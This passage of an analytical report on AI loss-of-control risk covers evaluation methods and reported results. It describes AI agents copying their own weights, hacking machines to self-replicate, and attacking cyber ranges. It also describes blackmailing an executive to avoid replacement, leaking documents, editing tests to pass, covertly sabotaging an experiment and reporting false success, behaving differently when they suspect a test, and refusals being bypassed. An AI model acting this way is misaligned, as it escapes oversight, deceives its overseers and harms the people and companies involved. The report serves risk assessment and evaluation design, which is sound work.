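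For the agent that maintains a company's servers, the event tree gave the chance of catastrophe for each copy that gets out, but not how often copies get out. The replacements in the table supply that rate. Suppose the company runs the agent a million times a year, the agent can read its own model files in 1% of those runs, and it tries to copy them out in one in 100,000 of the runs where it can read them. That makes 0.1 attempts a year. If 5% of attempts get past the safeguards, 0.005 copies get out per year. The chance of catastrophe is then about 1 in 1.3 million per year using the event tree's figure of 1 in 6,700, or about 1 in 32,000 using the figure of 1 in 160 that allowed for hidden capability. All of these inputs are invented, and how often the agent tries to copy its files has the least evidence behind it. An error of a factor of a thousand in that input would change the answer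 by the same factor.

An agent's attempts are also less independent than those of unrelated gangs might be, because every run uses the same AI model. An average of 0.1 attempts a year could mean that any version of the agent might occasionally try. It could also mean a 99% chance that the agent never tries and a 1% chance that it has a tendency to try once in every 1,000 opportunities. In the second case, the company will most likely see no attempts, but if the tendency exists, the company will face about ten in a year, with a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. An assessor who reports only the average hides this difference and the value of watching closely for a first attempt.

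### False precision

The obvious objection is that these calculations make guesses look like measurements. A figure of "$3.8 million a year" looks measured, and people may repeat it without its caveats. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

They argue that the numbers are still worth publishing because other people can then find the part they disagree with. A reader who thinks that ten gangs is too few can see which share of the 700 to dispute. Two readers can agree that a risk is "very low but not negligible" and still have in mind risks that differ by a factor of a hundred. If the March study's organisers had asked only whether AI helps criminals, for example, they would probably not have found out that the two groups read the same benchmark so differently. Numbers also let a developer ask how much a safeguard reduces the risk.

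Wide ranges address only part of the objection, because they cover uncertainty about the inputs but not about the model's structure, which the organisers chose. SaferAI's risk models hold defences fixed, although firms that lose more money will spend more on security. They also do not directly model how higher profits might attract more gangs. Experts could therefore agree on the estimate for every step and still reject the total. A useful check would be to ask them to estimate the total loss separately and compare that with the simulated figure. A large gap would suggest that the risk model leaves something out or that the experts had a different scenario in mind.

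SaferAI asked experts to estimate average damage, which is a further weakness for extreme risks. Suppose that 999 attacks in 1,000 cost $1 million each and the other costs $10 billion. The average is about $11 million, and the rare attack accounts for 91% of it. SaferAI acknowledges in its report that people are bad at allowing for such cases intuitively and that the extremes need a separate model. It also accepts that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses exceed a given amount, which is what the curve recommended by Kaplan and Garrick shows.

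How much precision an assessor needs depends on the decision. If a developer's limit were $1 billion a year, an estimate of $1 million to $50 million would be reassuring even if several inputs were badly wrong, provided the structure of the estimate was sound. An estimate of $50 million to $5 billion would not show whether the risk was within the limit, and the developer would do better to collect evidence on the most uncertain factor than to argue about the midpoint. An assessor can compare safeguards while knowing much less. In the server example, cutting the share of runs that can read the model files from 1% to 0.1% makes the estimated risk ten times smaller, whatever the agent's chance of trying and succeeding in those runs, as long as that chance stays the same in the runs that still have access.

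## Testing whether an agent can do it

The risk estimate for the agent that maintains a company's servers used a made-up 5% chance that an attempt to copy its files gets past the safeguards. A capability evaluation replaces such guesses with measurements. Testers turn a step of the scenario into a task, give it to the agent on machines where it should do no damage, and count how often it succeeds.

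### From a scenario to a set of tasks

In March 2024 METR published an example protocol that is still a useful template. It covers agents that can do harmful work from start to finish without waiting for people, whether they act on their own or follow the directions of someone who has stolen their weights. It would miss a model that is extremely persuasive but bad with computers. METR wanted a small team to be able to complete the evaluation in about a month for around $2 million, so that developers could afford to repeat it as their models improved.

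Testers take the tasks from the steps of a scenario. For autonomous replication, METR's 2023 study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, tested whether agents could set up a Bitcoin wallet (a step towards acquiring money), install a language model on a rented server (running copies) and write a script that restarts the agent whenever its machine reboots (staying in operation). METR chose 12 tasks that it considered easier than replicating in the real world. An agent that can replicate should solve most or all of them, so failing many of them is evidence that it can't replicate. If an agent succeeds, testers need harder tasks to find out whether it can. METR also supplied ready-made accounts for most tasks, because agents often failed to sign up for online services and would have kept getting stuck there.

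Testers then need a common scale of difficulty. The 2024 protocol rates tasks by how long a skilled person would take and sorts them into seven levels. Tasks at each level take about four times as long as those at the level below.

| Level | Human working time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | Answer a very quick research question |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | Fix a small bug |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | Repair a faulty server |
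| 3 | 1–4 hours | Work out what a hidden function computes |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | Reproduce a machine-learning paper |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | Find duplicate payments across currencies and time zones |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | Take over a vulnerable network of computers |

Measuring a task by how long it takes a person is fairly objective, and it lets testers compare an agent's costs with a person's. METR admits that it is not a great measure of how hard a task is for a model. The scale also had only one or two tasks in its top two levels.

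The next step is elicitation, in which the testers improve the agent's prompts, tools and training on one set of tasks. They then measure it on a separate set, since otherwise they might only be teaching it the answers. METR considers elicitation sufficient when another team could not quickly and predictably get better results. The agent gets a computing budget of at least twice what a person would cost for the same task. Afterwards, somebody reads the record of every run that fell short of full marks, because a bug in the task or an ambiguous instruction can make a capable agent look weak.

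### Scoring, and a margin for what testers missed

METR's protocol turns the results into one number. Testers average the success rates within each level and add up the seven averages to get a total, *L*. They then convert this total into a length of task in hours, *H*:

H = 4ᴸ / 60

If an agent succeeds at 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks in the first five levels and none in the last two, then *L* is 3.34 and *H* is about 1.7 hours. At that length, the agent's failures on shorter tasks balance its successes on longer ones. Every extra half level in *L* doubles *H*.

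METR defends using average success rates on the grounds that its tasks are mostly routine and a replicating agent would have to complete dozens of them in a row. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each task would get through 24 in a row only about 8% of the time. This argument doesn't hold for tasks where a single success would be catastrophic, such as building a weapon, because an agent that succeeds one time in ten could already be dangerous. For those tasks, METR suggests giving the agent perhaps ten times the budget and letting it decide how to spend it.

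Results also vary a lot between identical runs. If a developer needs to be 95% confident that its agent is below a limit, but the uncertainty range includes that limit, METR's protocol requires the developer to rerun the tasks or treat the agent as above the limit.

The last step is to add a margin for improvements made after the test. A thief might train the model further, outsiders might find better prompts, or the developer might build a larger version. Suppose a developer's limit is 4 hours and its agent scores 2.5 hours. If further work could plausibly add half a level, doubling the score to 5 hours, the agent is over the limit. METR gave no general figure for the margin, but it did give one very cautious bound: an agent that scores below 1 hour is unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer scales it up fourfold. Leading agents now score far above an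 hour on METR's later and somewhat different measure of time horizons, so this bound no longer applies to them.

METR expected that a developer whose agent crossed such an early limit would often pause and build better tests before paying for expensive safeguards. It also saw a danger that a developer under commercial pressure could design the new tests to get the result it wants.

### Replication tests from 2023 to 2025

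METR's 2023 study tested four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, in 48 runs. The agents solved only the easiest tasks, such as finding a password in a file system. They often proposed sensible plans and completed many individual steps, but failed when something went wrong. In one run, the agent had to obtain a consenting student's login details by email, with METR intercepting the messages. It wrote a personalised email based on research into a different person with the same name. When the models refused requests, staff rewrote the refusals and let the agent carry on, to test ability rather than willingness. METR concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate, but that its tests could not rule this out for the next generation.

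RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, has 20 families of tasks in four domains: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, setting up copies on new machines, and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. The scores are "pass@10", the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. An agent that succeeds only 7% of the time in a single attempt would pass 50% on this measure, because 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.52. The measure is fair for a step the agent can retry unnoticed, but it overstates the agent's chances on a step where the first failure sets off an alarm. RepliBench also tests each ability separately, so it does not measure whether an agent could carry out the whole sequence.

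In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), a team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether agents could complete the sequence of steps needed to copy themselves to a second machine. The agent had to gain access to that machine, transfer its files, get the model running there and start its own scaffold, so that a separate copy answered requests. The team gave 32 models ten attempts each, and 11 succeeded at least once. The best model succeeded in 70% of attempts, and one small enough to run on a good personal computer succeeded in 30%. Models that scored higher on a general benchmark tended to replicate more often.

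These results were very different from those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models had completed few of the key tasks in the companies' own tests. The Fudan team argues that the companies had not elicited their models' full ability, and says they published too little about their scaffolds for anyone to check. That may be part of the explanation, but the Fudan setup was also easy. The instructions included the address and passkey for the second machine, which was a virtual machine on the same physical server with a suitable chip already installed. Scripts for starting the model were in the agent's own folder. The agent did not have to earn money, break in or avoid anyone. It did have to notice that some necessary software was missing from the installation list, because the team had removed it.

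METR and others had also given their agents accounts. The Fudan result is good evidence that copying and restarting a model was no longer an obstacle for many freely available models, some of them by mid-2024, but weak evidence about the steps before and after. In a further test, an agent using one of the more successful models coped with missing software, busy network ports and a full disk. The team also reports that this agent avoided being shut down, but that finding is based on a single run.

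### Copying as a by-product of another job

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is version 1.5 of a broad set of tests and covers 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its self-replication test builds on an experiment in the previous version, where nobody told the agent to copy itself. The agent's job was to keep an online service responsive under changing demand, using Kubernetes, a common program for running many copies of a service across a group of machines.

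In that experiment, larger models within a family had a higher risk of replicating too much, but ability alone did not predict the outcome, since some highly capable models stayed within their limits while others of similar ability started copies without restraint. Models that reason explicitly before acting tended to be more restrained. Scarce resources made some models replicate less, but a threat of shutdown could make them replicate again even when instructed not to. Version 1.5 adds a harsher scenario in which an automatic process keeps removing copies to free up resources. The agent often has to set up an independent copy elsewhere in the cluster to keep the service available.

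These tests are better evidence of whether an agent respects a quota than of whether it could survive outside the company. A competent engineer would also start more copies when demand rises, and Kubernetes makes this simple, so doing it is limited evidence of ability. For the server agent, though, scaling up in this way could realistically produce unauthorised copies, because it requires neither a criminal's involvement nor an escape plan.

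### Breaking in and copying

The May 2026 study *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by the research organisation Palisade, added the step that the Fudan team had left out by requiring the agent to break into a second machine before copying a model onto it. Palisade ran more than 1,000 experiments and recorded how far each attempt got. The table shows results for three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, excluding runs in which the model refused.

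| Stage reached | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of the target machine | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Model files copied | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Model started | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Copy answers requests | 6% | 16% | 81% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, while GPT-5.4 did so in 33% of runs. All three versions broke into these targets easily, and nearly all of the improvement came in moving very large files and getting the software to run. Someone who saw only the final success rates might wrongly conclude that the models had become better at hacking.

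Palisade had the companies' models install an openly available model, Qwen, instead of copying themselves, because their own weights are kept on the companies' servers. The Qwen models did copy themselves. The most successful, a fairly small one, produced a working copy in 16 of 48 runs, also 33%. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 22% to 47%.

Success rates also depend on how refusals are counted. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs. It succeeded in 33% of the runs where it didn't refuse, and in 15% of all runs. The higher figure is the right measure of capability, particularly since the researchers found that presenting the task as a hacking contest could get round the Qwen models' refusals.

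In one demonstration, Palisade gave a Qwen agent a single prompt and no further input. The agent spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy attacking the next machine. Whether the population would keep growing depends on how many working copies each copy makes before somebody removes it. If an attempt takes an hour and succeeds a third of the time, a copy has to last more than three hours to replace itself on average. Palisade cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, which would be plenty of time if suitable targets were easy to find.

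The test machines were probably easier to attack than real ones. Palisade told the agent which machine to attack, and each had one simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where real applications rarely keep them. Each also had the expensive chips needed to run the model. Palisade did not test whether the agent could find machines on the internet that are reachable, vulnerable and well enough equipped, which it thinks is the main bottleneck.

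According to Palisade, by the time of this study Anthropic had dropped replication from the capabilities that trigger its ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI had moved it to a category of research topics that no longer delay a release.

### A 32-step attack on a network

An agent usually needs more than one break-in to take over other people's machines. AISI built a simulated company network, a "cyber range" called The Last Ones, to test longer attacks. It has about 20 machines on four connected networks. The agent starts with access to one part and has to complete 32 steps to take over the whole range, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

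In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

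In later tests, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but the first complete runs of Cooling Tower are harder to attribute to luck. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI took this to mean the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

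Tests of newer models suggest further progress, though on different tasks. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them. The range has no defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. A later AISI report still lists these gaps. They let the agent try again after a noisy mistake at step 5 that could end a real attack.

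### Why a score can be too low

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better prompts, tools or training. A larger budget alone can also improve results. On its ranges, AISI let each run of Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and the agent's progress was still increasing with budget at that cap. An attacker who can afford more tokens could therefore expect better results than the published ones. A score can also become too low when a newer version of a model keeps the same name, as happened with Mythos Preview.

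An agent's success also depends on its scaffold. In Palisade's study, Qwen runs that failed late typically did so because the agent ran out of room for text or time for a file transfer. The researchers had already split the job between two agents to save room, but they did not train any model for replication or tailor the scaffold to it. These models could therefore probably achieve higher success rates than the study found.

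METR considers a month of serious work by a developer's own team to be moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and progress elsewhere may make the same gains easy a year later.

A developer that wants to avoid costly safeguards can also get a low score deliberately, and easily, by doing a poor job of elicitation. It doesn't need to know the test questions, because a model trained as a helpful chatbot does badly on long autonomous tasks unless somebody adapts it. METR therefore cares more about checking the developer's elicitation effort than about keeping the tasks secret. Outside evaluators could do the elicitation themselves or inspect the developer's report. Secrecy does help against a developer that trains its model to fail the specific test tasks, since general elicitation would not undo that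 training.

The model itself might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this only during tests, it would have to recognise that it is being tested. Uuk and colleagues assessed two studies of sandbagging and rated both as "speculative", one because it may not have measured sandbagging and the other because its setting was too artificial. The evidence that models sandbag on their own is therefore weak, but sandbagging could still explain any result suggesting that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

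Testers can check whether an agent's success rate approaches 100% as tasks get easier, as it should. METR treats an agent that fails many short tasks but completes some month-long ones as a warning that the overall score is misleading. This check would catch a clumsy attempt to underperform on purpose, but a model that deliberately failed every task above a certain difficulty would look just like a weaker model. Further training on similar tasks would be a better way to find out what such a model can do.

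### Why a score can be too high

Simplified environments can make agents look more capable than they are. The Fudan agents had a passkey, the Palisade agents had a vulnerable target with the right chips, and the agents in AISI's range had no opponents. Each simplification removes or eases a step that the scenario depends on. Agents may also remember answers to similar problems from training, or exploit a loophole in the scoring, which is a particular problem on long tasks.

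An assessor can deal with some of this by asking which real situation the test resembles. A range without defenders is a reasonable stand-in for a small firm with no security staff, but a poor one for a bank. In a risk model, AISI's result belongs in the branch where no defenders are watching. Palisade's 81% is the chance of success once the agent has found an easy and well-equipped machine, so the assessor must multiply it by the chance of finding one. If one search in a hundred turned up such a machine, the chance of success would be about 0.8% per search.

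The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, and AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack. AISI also needs harder ranges because undefended ones will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. But realism also carries risks. In some cyber tests in 2026, agents broke into the systems of real companies.

The two kinds of error do not cancel out predictably. If a test uses a weak scaffold in an easy environment, its result is weak evidence of what a determined attacker with good tools could do against a real defence. Adding a margin for elicitation makes the score more cautious but doesn't make the environment more realistic.

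### Grading the evidence

In their October 2026 review of eight properties linked to loss of control, Uuk and colleagues graded how well each of 19 studies supports the claim people base on it. Three authors separately rated every study as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on each of three kinds of validity, and settled differences by majority vote.

- Construct validity is whether the test measures the property at all. If an agent recognises a public benchmark, for example, it may be aware of its situation or may simply remember the questions.
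- Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property. A replication test that leaves out earning money or avoiding detection covers only part of it.
- External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment, with other models and in real conditions.

A study's finding is rated "speculative" if any of its grades is "insufficient". Otherwise, mostly cautious grades make the property "weakly plausible", or "weakly implausible" if the study found against it, and mostly reasonable grades change "weakly" to "highly". The only "highly" rating went to a negative finding, from a study in which models failed tests of situational awareness. No study was graded "reasonable" for external validity. The overall rating for loss of control was "weakly plausible".

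Uuk and colleagues rated autonomous replication as speculative because the Fudan study and RepliBench reached conflicting results. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. The Fudan study tested a complete but easy sequence, while RepliBench tested a wider range of separate and sometimes harder abilities, so a model could easily do well on one and fall short on the other. Uuk and colleagues call the two studies complementary.

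The grades also depend on who gives them. In the paper's sensitivity check, a strict rater would call six of the eight properties speculative, including agency and self-preservation. A lenient rater would raise replication to weakly plausible, and both agency and strategic deception to highly plausible. The paper does not test how much its conclusions depend on the rules for combining grades.

The review found weak evidence, but this does not mean the risk is low, because its grades describe the quality of studies rather than probabilities. A study with a positive result in an artificial setting can get the same grade, "speculative", as one that finds nothing. The review's search ended in August 2025, so it includes neither the Palisade study nor the complete runs of AISI's range. Newer studies might not get better grades for external validity, but they show agents doing things that earlier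 agents could not.

A test that finds nothing, like a failed red-team attack, should lower the estimated risk only slightly if it was unlikely to reveal the ability. Reporting such a result as "no evidence of replication" is accurate, but a reader could easily mistake it for the result of a much stronger test.

The studies also examine one property at a time. An agent that can both copy itself and recognise when people are watching may be more dangerous than the separate results suggest, and no accepted model describes how such abilities combine. The theoretical argument about agents that seek resources and resist shutdown mostly concerns systems more capable than those in the review, so weak findings about current agents do not refute it.

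Weak evidence doesn't justify assuming the worst. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence, and recommend funding better tests, monitoring after release and independent evaluators. A developer can often spend less by changing the conditions that the weak test left uncertain, for example by removing the server agent's access to its own model files.

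## Testing whether an agent would do it

Capability tests don't measure how often an agent that can take a harmful step would take it. In the risk estimate for the agent that maintains a company's servers, the guess about this frequency had the least evidence behind it. Testers use propensity evaluations to replace such guesses.

### How testers build a propensity evaluation

The tester gives the agent a legitimate task, puts an obstacle in its way, and leaves open a way around it that breaks a rule. Suppose the server agent has to speed up a slow service and may use only the company's own machines. Those machines are full, and a file in the agent's folder contains a key to an outside cloud account. The agent can tell the staff it is stuck or use the key. The tester runs the scenario many times and counts how often the agent uses the key.

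The scenario needs a permitted way out, such as asking the staff, because otherwise the agent can only fail or break the rule. The tester should also score what the agent did on the machines, since its own report may leave out the important part. Capability testers try to get past refusals, but a propensity tester should record a refusal as the result.

The tester can't tell from a single rate why the agent overstepped, so they repeat the scenario with one change at a time, such as adding a deadline or repeating the rule. They also run a control version in which the agent has no reason to use the key, to see whether it uses it anyway.

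### When the agent loses sight of its limits

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, independently varied three factors in a simulated workplace: whether the agent was under pressure such as a deadline, whether it could still see its operator's restrictions, and whether it had a tool whose use would break them. They ran five models through six kinds of work in all eight combinations, five times each, for a total of 1,200 runs. Follow-up experiments brought the total to 1,800.

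The second factor imitates a weakness of real scaffolds, whose summaries of long runs can keep the goal but drop a prohibition. In one task, the operator asked the agent to plan how to undo a faulty software release but not to carry out the plan, and to wait for the release owner if a trial failed. After the trial failed, the agent changed the live system when the summary contained only the goal, the failed trial and the available older version, but the same model asked the release owner for permission when the summary included the restriction.

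Ying and colleagues call any unauthorised action that takes effect a "loss of control", but most of these actions were far milder than that phrase suggests, so "violation" is a better word. The table shows results for the first six kinds of work, with 300 runs in each row.

| Agent can see the restrictions | Forbidden tool available | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| No | No | 0% |
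| Yes | Yes | 9.3% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

The two zeros follow from the design, because an agent cannot commit a violation when no forbidden action is available. When the tool was available, leaving out the restrictions raised the violation rate from 9.3% to 55%. Still, 28 of the 193 violations happened while the agent could see the rule it was breaking. Pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49% to 61% when the tool was available and the restrictions were missing.

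The researchers then tested agents on ten new kinds of work, including issuing refunds and suspending accounts, with all three factors at their riskiest setting. Violations occurred in 62% of 250 runs. The rate was lowest for granting access rights (20%) and highest for undoing a software release (100%), and it varied widely between models.

| Model | First six kinds of work, low pressure | First six, high pressure | Ten new kinds, high pressure |
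|---|---|---|---|
| HY4 Preview | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 33% | 43% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 37% | 63% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50% | 67% | 84% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 87% | 80% | 92% |

(In every column, the restrictions were missing and the forbidden tool was available.)

When the researchers repeated the 250 runs with the restrictions visible, no agent broke them. Summarising did not cause violations by itself. In the four kinds of work with the highest violation rates, agents broke the restrictions in none of 100 runs when the summary kept them, compared with 87% of runs when it left them out.

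This experiment may not measure a propensity to overstep, because an agent that can no longer see a prohibition isn't defying it. The runs are better evidence of whether an agent checks with someone before taking a drastic step that its instructions don't address. The models differ on this, with HY4 Preview ending safely in 70% of the new runs and MiniMax M2.7 in 8%.

Ying and colleagues also removed the restrictions on purpose, so their results do not show how often ordinary summaries lose them, which matters for deciding what to fix. At the rates in the first table, and if forbidden tools are equally available whether or not the agent can see the restriction, lost restrictions would cause most violations only if they went missing in more than about one run in seven. Below that, most violations would come from agents that can see the rule. In the ten new kinds of work, however, agents never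 broke a rule they could see, which suggests that lost restrictions are the main cause there. A developer can easily guard against losing restrictions by keeping them outside the text that the scaffold summarises.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

An agent can look worse than it is if the evaluation gives it no way to stop. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the automatic tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that the answer is 2 while a test requires 3. An agent that follows the instructions cannot pass, so every pass counts as cheating and nobody has to judge the agent's intentions.

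Agents were told to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the larger tasks when one expected value was wrong, and on 54% when the tests contradicted each other. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

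The prompt told agents to stop, but the scaffold kept them going for a fixed number of turns and reported each failed test to them. Zhong and colleagues then let agents hand a faulty task to a human by submitting a set phrase, which ended the run. On the tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and OpenAI's o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The prompt's wording also had a large effect. On a set of simpler tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with a strict one.

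Most of the 54% therefore reflected the lack of an exit rather than a fixed tendency to cheat. Real agents sometimes lack an exit too. Anthropic's 2026 assessment of four incidents describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that repeatedly tried to abandon a hacking exercise it could no longer solve. A faulty scaffold failed to carry out the agent's command to quit, and the agent went on to break into an outside party's machine.

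In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) audited 102 agent-safety evaluations and found that only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome. ImpossibleBench did not record how often agents used the exit. Evaluations also tend to report a single rate at a fixed step limit, which does not show how the risk builds up with each attempt.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

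In June 2025, Anthropic published its agentic misalignment experiments, in which 16 models managed email at a fictional company. In the main version, the model's instructions were to serve American interests. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with a system that had different goals. Across 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him 96% of the time and GPT-4.1 80% of the time.

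Anthropic then removed one motive at a time. With the threat of replacement but no conflict over goals, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs, while GPT-4.1 never did. In a second scenario, with a conflict over goals but no threat, every model leaked confidential documents to a supposed rival company, at rates ranging from 4% to 100% of runs. With neither motive, no model blackmailed anyone and one model leaked documents once.

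A contributor to the forum discussion *Apollo Research did not find any instances of egregious misalignment* objects that many of the most alarming failures depend on corrupted goals or strange incentives that typical deployments may lack. Anthropic's description of its experiment supports much of this objection. The researchers repeatedly revised their prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that nobody could reach the board, and that his likely successors agreed with him, which left blackmail as the only apparent option. They also acknowledge that a model may have used the executive's affair because the detail stood out enough to seem meant for use.

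The control runs partly answer the objection, because they also gave the models sensitive personal information and no model used it for blackmail. But nothing threatened the models in those runs, so a model following a plot would have had no reason for blackmail either, and the controls cannot rule out that explanation. Another reply is that the experiments were meant to find out what models might do, not how often they do it. A contrived scenario is enough for that purpose, and a widely used model will meet some strange situations. Prompts tuned on Claude also worked on most other developers' models, so the behaviour was not a quirk of one company's training.

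Both sides can accept that the 96% blackmail rate shows safety training had not ruled out blackmail. The rate doesn't measure how likely a deployed agent is to blackmail someone, and Anthropic said it knew of no real cases. The experiments also show a limit to the reassuring result in *The Missing Boundary*, because a visible rule seems to work much less well when the agent has a strong reason to break it. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell only to 37%.

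### New scenarios for the models of 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Because the scenario is public, a good result may partly reflect a model's familiarity with it, so they tested newer models in new scenarios.

In one scenario, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds and its managers had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced a data file with zeros and reported that the experiment had succeeded. Kimi K2.6 concealed an intervention once. The other ten models never concealed one in 200 runs, although all of them sometimes blocked or changed the experiment openly. In another scenario, a dishonest founder asked the agent to tidy up company records.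 DeepSeek V4 altered incriminating records in all 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none.

The objection to staging also applies here, since the researchers looked for situations that made particular models fail. They warn against using the rates to rank models, because a low rate may only mean that nobody found a version of the scenario that makes that model fail.

They also found that a model's grading can depend on how it is told its labels will be used, which is a problem because most of these tests use models as graders. They asked models to label transcripts in which an agent had refused its operator's instructions. Claude Mythos Preview wrongly labelled the refusals as compliance in 86% of cases when told that the correct label would be used to train future models out of such refusals, but in only 17% when told that the wrong label would be used that way. Stricter definitions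 reduced the wrong labels to 7%, but the model then mostly declined to give a valid label. GPT-5.5 made far fewer errors under the original wording (11%), though the transcripts involved values that Claude models tend to defend. A rule-based check of what changed on the machines, like the one in *The Missing Boundary*, avoids this problem.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In one version of the 2025 blackmail scenario, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether the situation was a test. Across 500 runs, the model called it a test 65% of the time and real 21% of the time, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed an executive in 6.5% of the runs it called a test and 55% of those it called real.

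This suggests that a test can make a model look safer than it is. But the instruction to think about testing also changed the model's behaviour. Even if Claude Opus 4 had used blackmail in every run where it gave no verdict, its overall rate would have been about 30%, compared with at least 86% without the instruction. Its stated verdict may also not reflect what drove its choice.

Changing a model's internal state gives more direct evidence of whether its good behaviour depends on recognising a test. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing internal representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. The increase is modest, and the intervention may have had other effects, but it means that the model's perfect score had depended partly on recognising the test.

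Models differ in how often they mention that they might be in a test. In the scenario with the disputed experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 5, and each of the others in at most 2. These counts miss any suspicion that a model doesn't write down. Gemini 3.1 Pro concealed its sabotage in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a test and in 4 of the other 8. These are too few runs to show whether awareness of a possible test affected concealment.

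Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because an agent has less reason for restraint if it believes that nobody can get hurt. After its models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking exercises, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents. In one simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better towards a real company.

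Agents might also convince themselves that the real company was simulated. In the original incident, Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it had reached the real internet. When Anthropic replayed the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model largely carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An agent's belief that it is in a test can therefore cause harm in real use as well as distort evaluations.

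An assessor can learn more by varying how realistic the scenario looks, as one of the factors in the test, and reporting how much the agent's behaviour changes than by adding a fixed margin to the results. A fixed margin cannot correct for errors in the test, because their direction may differ between models and scenarios.

### Predicting simulated failures and real ones

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to combine many separate tests into one prediction. They gave 13 models 29 tasks that measure misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring. They then multiplied the three results:

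score = motive × capability × evasion

Because the factors are multiplied, a low value on any one of them keeps the score low. The models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These are index values, not probabilities of losing control.

To check the score, the researchers placed each model in 20 longer scenarios with 20 variants each. They counted a failure when the agent completed a harmful objective and a monitoring model did not detect it. The correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84 across the 13 models, and 0.57 across individual pairs of model and scenario. The score therefore accounts for about 70% of the variation between models but only about a third of the variation between pairs, so it is better at identifying risky models than at predicting which situations will go wrong. The 0.84 figure is also imprecise, because with only 13 models the 95% confidence interval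 is about 0.54 to 0.95, and five of the models come from the same Qwen family.

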